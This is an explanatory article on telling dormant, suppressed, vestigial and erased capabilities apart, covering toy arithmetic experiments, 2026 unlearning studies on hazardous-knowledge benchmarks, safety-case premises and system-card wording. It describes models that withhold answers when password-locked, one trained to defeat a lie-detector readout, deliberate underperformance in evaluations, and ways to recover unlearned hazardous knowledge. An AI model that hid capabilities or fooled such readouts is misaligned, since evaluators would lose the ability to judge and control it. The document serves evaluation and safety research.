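The next test measures the component skills of long multiplication separately. The half-taught network gets 99% of single-digit products and 97% of column additions right. When the researcher supplies correct partial products, it gets 95% of the long multiplications right. Given wrong ones, it gets none right, but 94% of its answers are the correct sum of the wrong numbers, which shows that it is using them. The calculator network gives similar results. The refusal network withholds every answer, and the erased network fails.

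Earlier checkpoints distinguish the calculator network from the half-taught one. The calculator network scored 91% before its developers gave it a calculator, while the half-taught network never scored above 0% with any prompt. The refusal network scored 93% before its tutor training, and the erased network once scored 90%.

Given this history, the researcher tries another prompt, which tells the calculator network that its calculator is broken. The network now scores 62%. Disabling the components that multiplied at the earlier checkpoint reduces the score to 1%. Disabling the same number of other components makes little difference, so the network is using its old mechanism rather than a new one.

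The refusal and erased networks still score 0%. The researcher trains a linear probe to read the hundreds digit of the product, which is 6 for 347 × 682, and tests it on new questions. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The probe scores 96% on the refusal network, 12% on the erased network and 11% on an untrained one. The refusal network must be computing something close to the product, because a linear probe can't compute that digit from the factors alone.

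Comparing the refusal network's weights before and after the tutor training shows that one component changed a lot. Disabling it immediately raises the score to 87%, while disabling other components of the same size has no effect. This establishes suppression. Disabling the component would also have restored a bypassed mechanism, but then the probe would not have found the product while the component was still active.

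Relearning comes last because it requires the matched networks. The researcher trains five untrained networks with different random seeds, and counts how many examples every network needs to reach 80%:

| Network (invented results) | Examples needed | Reduction compared with the untrained average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, average of five | 12,000 | – |
| Quick-answer | 60 | 99.5% |
| Refusal | 60 | 99.5% |
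| Calculator | 600 | 95% |
| Half-taught | 4,000 | 67% |
| Erased | 11,800 | 2% |

The untrained networks need between 11,000 and 13,000 examples, so the erased network's 2% is well within chance variation. The quick-answer and refusal networks relearn equally fast, so this test alone could not have distinguished dormancy from suppression. The half-taught network's 67% shows how much knowing the times tables and column addition helps, which supports calling them precursors. This figure is not savings in the strict sense, because the network never had the skill.

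### Two labels at once, and cases that stay open

The calculator network's multiplication was both vestigial and dormant, and backup heads could be too. A backup head is both if it was the main head for its task at an earlier checkpoint and now matters only when its replacement fails. If it was never the main head, it may be dormant, but it is not vestigial.

Parts can also have two labels. In Plantinga and colleagues' networks, the early layers developed while the network was learning German, and it now uses them for French, so to that extent they are co-opted. They are also precursors of German speech recognition, which the network has lost but relearns faster because of them. So a precursor can be what remains of a skill the network once had.

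Some cases can't be decided from the finished network alone. Suppose a network can recall the times tables and do column addition but can't do long multiplication. It may never have learned to combine the two skills, or it may have learned to and then lost the ability. The finished weights could be identical in both cases, and then only earlier checkpoints would tell them apart.

The word "suppressed" can also mislead, because it implies that later training blocked the skill. If disabling a component makes a network multiply, the component was blocking that skill, but the network may have learned both the skill and the block in the same stage of training.

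When only the finished model is available, researchers can train similar networks and save their checkpoints. If the skill appears and then fades in nearly all of these networks, it probably did so in the original model too. This is weaker evidence than the original's own checkpoints, since what a network learns depends partly on chance.

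## Where research papers and safety evaluations confuse the four

In September 2026, two papers reported on the same language model, Zephyr-7B-beta, after the same two kinds of unlearning. One counted the result as erasure and the other as suppression. Both tested the model on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The two unlearning methods work differently:

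- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations towards a random direction when the text concerns the unwanted topic.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* looks for the answer that a model recognises as correct. It reads the activations x at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. From questions that the model answers correctly, it computes a direction,

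w = average of (x_correct − mean of x_wrong),

and for a new question it picks the option that lies furthest along w. This scored 93% on a password-locked model and 90% on a circuit-broken one, both of which were withholding their answers. After RMU, the score on Gemma-2-9B fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions that the model had never known. On Zephyr it fell from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO, where guessing would give 25%.

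Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, instead trained a decoder at each layer to write out full answers, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. The decoders recovered substantial hazardous content, even from models whose own output scored almost zero. RMU had done better than NPO on the multiple-choice version of the test, but the decoders recovered more hazardous content from RMU models than from NPO models.

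These measurements are compatible, since a trained decoder can extract information that a single direction misses. The papers disagree because *A Lie Detector Test* counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger restores it, while Reisizadeh and colleagues count it as retained if a trained decoder can extract it.

### Does either verdict hold up?

*A Lie Detector Test* states its criterion explicitly, but the criterion depends on what the tester knows. Without the password, the researchers would have to classify a locked model as erased.

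The paper also contains a counterexample to its own interpretation of a silent readout. Its author trained a model both to withhold answers and to defeat the readout. The readout fell to its level for questions the model couldn't answer, yet the model still scored 71% when given its trigger. A silent readout after unlearning therefore can't establish that "the knowledge is gone and not held back at the output", although the paper suggests it can. The results still support the narrower conclusion that RMU and NPO weaken a signal that most forms of concealment leave intact.

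Reisizadeh and colleagues support their verdict with a proof that output and activations can come apart. It gives an upper limit on what the output reveals,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S),

where S is the sensitive answer, Z is the next token and C is the text so far. The proof considers one direction in the activations. Their average position along it for each answer is μ_S, and ε is how strongly the final layer responds to movement along it. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about S, however much the activations contain. This shows that suppression without erasure is possible, but not that NPO or RMU produces it.

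The decoder results are more direct evidence, but questions on one topic share facts, so the decoder, like any trained probe, may have learned some of the material itself. *Association Restoration Test* (2026), a paper on unlearning in classifiers, cautions that even if information is readable, the model's own output layer may no longer be able to use it. So the decoder results are evidence against complete erasure, but they don't show that the original mechanism still works.

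Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked such tests on small models with a known history. Kaleem taught two language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of invented people, and prepared three kinds of reference model:

- The present models still knew all the birthplaces.
- The absent models had never learned 48 of them.
- The suppressed models had gone through NPO with their lower layers frozen, so those layers still carried the facts.

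Ordinary questions could barely distinguish suppressed capabilities from absent ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Linear probes, relearning, and the "logit lens", which applies a model's final readout to its earlier layers, did better, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 1.00.

Kaleem then examined models after ordinary NPO and RMU, with no layers frozen. Linear probes scored about the same on these models as on the absent models. But when Kaleem retrained them on half of the forgotten people, they improved more on the other half than an absent model did. On Qwen3, the AUROC for this difference was 0.82 after RMU and 0.58 to 0.61 after NPO. The NPO figure is weak evidence, because Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one absent model, and on other tests two absent models could differ by almost as much. The RMU figure is more convincing. It shows that something that speeds up relearning can survive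 even when linear probes no longer detect the forgotten facts, at least for one-word facts in small models.

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem. It used the logit lens to measure recall of the unwanted facts, found that it had fallen to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi, and took this as confirmation that the knowledge was gone from the model's internal representations. But in Kaleem's NPO models, the lens reading fell below that of a model that had never learned the facts, although relearning still gave some sign of them. The multilingual result therefore supports the claim that the facts are no longer readable with the logit lens, but not the stronger claim that they were removed.

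The opposite mistake is to treat every successful retraining as recovery. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) avoids this by comparing small networks retrained on the erased concept alone, on all concepts, and on unrelated concepts only. It treats easy recovery as expected when the network is retrained on the erased concept alone.

### What "unlearning" promises

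Much of this disagreement comes from the word "unlearning", which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse. They would reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. If D is all the training data and F is the part to forget, the unlearned model Θ′ should be nearly indistinguishable from a model Θ_R trained from scratch on D without F:

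Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

Here L is the distribution of models that the random elements of training can produce, Dist is the chosen distance measure, and τ is the tolerance.

They sort other work called unlearning into five kinds: making certain outputs less likely (as NPO does), scrambling internal representations (as RMU does), editing facts, training refusals, and adding controls when the model runs. People use these methods to carry out a policy, and someone has to decide what the policy covers. A request to forget Stephen King, for example, might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

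Yoon and colleagues define their term clearly and keep to it, but "unlearned" in their sense doesn't mean "erased". Suppose a developer must forget one arithmetic textbook out of a thousand. A model retrained without it would still multiply, so a perfectly unlearned model should too. In the other direction, a model could lose a fact entirely and still fail their test by behaving unlike a retrained model. Kaleem found that after RMU, the correct birthplace was on average more than 2,000 times less likely than in a model that had never learned it, and the gap after NPO was far larger. A model that never met these people has no reason to avoid their birthplaces. (This doesn't prove that the unlearned models still know which city is right, since they may have learned to avoid cities in general after those names.)

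Jang and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier without birds. It is the reference for successful unlearning of the fine-tuning data under Yoon and colleagues' definition, but a case of suppression under Jang and colleagues' own test.

Stricter vocabulary will help only if researchers agree on it, and so far they don't. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, follow other researchers in using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data and "unlearning" for removing a broader concept or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues propose almost the reverse. Researchers also disagree about "restoration", which Jang and colleagues use for bringing a forgotten class back, while *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses it for bringing a model closer to one that never saw the data.

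"Suppression" can also mean either what a method aims to do or what it does. Yoon and colleagues use the word for methods that aim to make outputs less likely, but such methods may do more than suppress. When Samanta and colleagues penalised one output of their autoencoder and left the encoder free to change, the internal signal shrank as well. They don't claim that language models behave the same way, or that the signal was completely deleted.

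A survey from July 2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, proposes three levels:

1. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer gives the unwanted output under standard prompts.
2. In representation-level attenuation, the information is weaker inside the model, but partial recovery may be possible.
3. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained without the data, both in its behaviour and internally.

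The levels separate three standards of evidence, but the first doesn't distinguish between suppressed, bypassed and erased knowledge, because a model in any of these conditions would pass the same test with standard prompts. Shankar and colleagues conclude that no method they reviewed achieves true forgetting in the sense of matching a retrained model. That conclusion holds, but it doesn't imply that every method left the knowledge intact.

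For that, they need evidence of recovery, and they cite some from Łucki and colleagues. Removing certain directions from an unlearned model's activations raised its score on the biology questions to 64.7%, about the same as the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. The intervention changed no weights and taught the model no biology, so the recovery is good evidence of suppression. It would not have counted under a criterion limited to prompts, passwords and triggers.

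| Source | Standard | Verdict on NPO and RMU |
|---|---|---|
| *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* | No prompt, password or trigger restores the answer | Erased |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | No trained decoder can recover the answer from the activations | Suppressed |
| Kaleem | Probes and relearning both match a model that never learned the facts | Probes say removed, relearning says not |
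| Yoon and colleagues | The model matches one retrained without the data | Not unlearning, because the methods have other aims |

### Two meanings of "dormant"

Mao and colleagues introduce dormant capability as what a model "already has but does not fully put to use". This is close to the definition here. Later they call a whole checkpoint dormant if neither correct nor random rewards improve it much. They define three stages by the average gain from correct rewards, Δ_GT, and from random ones, Δ_rand:

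| Stage | Δ_GT | Δ_rand |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | About 0 | About 0 |
| Receptive | Above 0 | About 0 |
| Autodidactic | Above 0 | Above 0 |

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised the model's arithmetic score by 0.4 points and random rewards raised it by 0.5, so the model was classed as "dormant". By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3, so it was classed as "receptive". The "dormant" checkpoint therefore shows the least sign of a dormant capability. At that point the model may have been unable to do arithmetic, and may even have lacked most of the component skills.

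Mao and colleagues apply the stage labels consistently, and their findings about the stages would hold under a different name. The stages vary by task. After 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards raised the model's score to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only to 8.5% on arithmetic.

A third use of "dormant" causes the more serious confusion. The paper proposes to measure dormant capability by the performance a model can reach with further training. That measure also counts precursors, so a large gain alone doesn't show that a capability was dormant.

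### "Latent" and "hidden"

"Latent" has even more meanings. *ProRL* (2026), a paper on systems that plan a series of recommendations to guide a user's interests, measures a pretrained model's "latent capacity" by sampling K plans and keeping the best. Here "latent" means dormant, and the paper states the sampling budget. *ProRL* concludes that reinforcement learning picks out good plans that the model could already produce, which holds for the K that the researchers tested. But it also says that training discovers plans "beyond the pretraining distribution". That claim needs separate evidence if sampling from the pretrained model yields equally good plans.

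*ShadowBench* (2026) uses "latent" for something visible in the text. Its researchers tried to make a reasoning model forget Elon Musk, then asked questions that it could answer only by working out that they were about him. According to the paper, the model "still explicitly identifies the target in its latent reasoning trace". A name written in the reasoning is neither dormant nor suppressed there, because it is part of the output. The visible name is stronger evidence than a probe would be for the paper's conclusion that the knowledge was not erased. But the result doesn't show that knowledge can survive without appearing anywhere in the text.

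"Hidden" is confusing because it is also a technical term. A network's hidden states are the activations between its input and its output, even when nothing is being concealed. When Reisizadeh and colleagues report "hidden-state leakage", they mean that a decoder can recover information from those activations. This does not establish whether later training is suppressing that information. Samanta and colleagues use "hidden" in the everyday sense in their title, *Hidden, Not Deleted*, and they justify it for the frozen autoencoder by restoring the output with a single bias.

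### Two premises of safety arguments

In safety evaluations, confusing these categories can affect whether a company releases a model. Companies may support a release with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, examine two premises on which safety cases often rely:

1. If a model doesn't show a capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it.
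2. Before a model develops a dangerous capability, evaluators will see precursors of it.

Dormant capabilities contradict the first premise. In a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo originally succeeded on 5% of tasks. With new tools and instructions, the same model succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with several attempts. Suppressed capabilities also contradict the premise, since a model may deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning can counter this when evaluators have good examples to train on, but they can't have examples of an attack that people haven't discovered. Even a precursor may cause harm if the model can learn the missing part from a long prompt.

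The best defence of the premise limits it to misuse by people. Attackers can use only the capabilities they can bring out. If evaluators are better at this than any likely attacker, their failure to bring out a capability is good evidence that attackers will fail too. Evaluators can have advantages such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart accept this defence in principle but think evaluations at the time fell short of what it requires. The defence also depends on keeping the weights secure, because a thief could fine-tune them too. And it doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use capabilities that no evaluator had found.

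Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that a failed test gives no strong evidence that a capability is absent. This is true of a test with one prompt, but too sweeping for a thorough search. One good demonstration is often enough to unlock a password-locked model, so if a thousand varied demonstrations fail to elicit a capability from another model, a simple lock is unlikely to be the reason. Some suppression can survive such a search, as circuit-broken models show, so a failed search makes a hidden capability less likely but doesn't rule it out.

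Under the second premise, a precursor always comes first and is always visible. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this can fail. The time between precursor and danger may be shorter than the time between tests, or a common cause may produce both at once. Apollo Research's precursor tests predicted scheming poorly, which shows that choosing and measuring the right precursor is also hard.

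Dormant capabilities also violate this premise. GPT-4 Turbo already had the skill when given better tools, so evaluators who took its 5% as an early sign of a skill that some later model would have, and scheduled their next test accordingly, would have been planning around a warning period that was already over. Vestigial mechanisms could also shorten the warning, because a model that once had a skill may need only a little training to regain it, without going through the stages that evaluators expect to see.

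The second premise can be defended without requiring a forecast. If evaluators know that a skill is necessary for every route to the danger, and test for it often and thoroughly, its absence gives them some time. They can also set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level, as a "safety buffer". Even a late warning can be enough to prevent misuse if the developer finds the capability before release and the weights stay secure. It may not be enough if the model is misaligned, because the model could do damage during training or internal use.

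### The wording of system cards in 2026

Barnett and Thiergart found that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks explicitly included a safety buffer, and that OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's relied on one implicitly. Some statements that companies published with their models in 2026 avoid both premises by reporting what a model can do.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model has reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. "With the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This is a claim about capability under stated conditions, although the conditions are vague. A success sets a lower limit on the capability, which later elicitation can only raise. The threshold applies to the dangerous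 capability itself, not to a precursor. Before release, OpenAI announced that it would initially restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, so the warning came before public access but after the model had the capability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparison, describing the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. But two models can be equal overall while one has a particular dangerous skill that tests haven't brought out. The comparison is more persuasive if evaluators searched both models equally hard, since a missed skill would then have to be harder to elicit in Opus 5 than in Fable 5. The card also reports that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

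The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that they are the same model, with the relevant safeguards lifted in Mythos. A careful reader can therefore tell that Fable still has the capabilities its safeguards block, although the card's wording that they "block its ability to perform tasks in high-risk domains" could, read literally, suggest that it lacks them. Evaluators should use Mythos to measure what the model can do and Fable to measure how well the safeguards hold.

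In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The card reports the models' cybersecurity capabilities separately from their behaviour.

### What an evaluator should do next

The same low score calls for different action depending on the diagnosis:

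| Diagnosis | How the capability could appear | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | A user finds a better prompt or adds tools. | Rate the model by its best result under any realistic conditions, and put safeguards in place before release. |
| Suppressed | Someone gets past the block, or removes it by fine-tuning or editing the weights. | Treat the capability as present, measure how much effort the block withstands, and protect the weights. |
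| Vestigial, with no prompt that revives it | Further training makes the old mechanism usable again. | Measure savings before offering customers fine-tuning, and repeat the test after each new round of training. |
| Precursor | Training, a long prompt or a tool supplies the missing part. | Find out what is missing and how little it takes to supply it, then schedule the next test to come sooner than that. |
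| Erased | Someone teaches the skill again. | Confirm the result against matched models that never had the skill, and keep the relevant material out of later training. |

An evaluator who doesn't yet know which diagnosis is right should start with prompts, tools and light fine-tuning on related tasks. These test for dormancy and suppression, the two conditions in which an attacker may already be able to use the capability.
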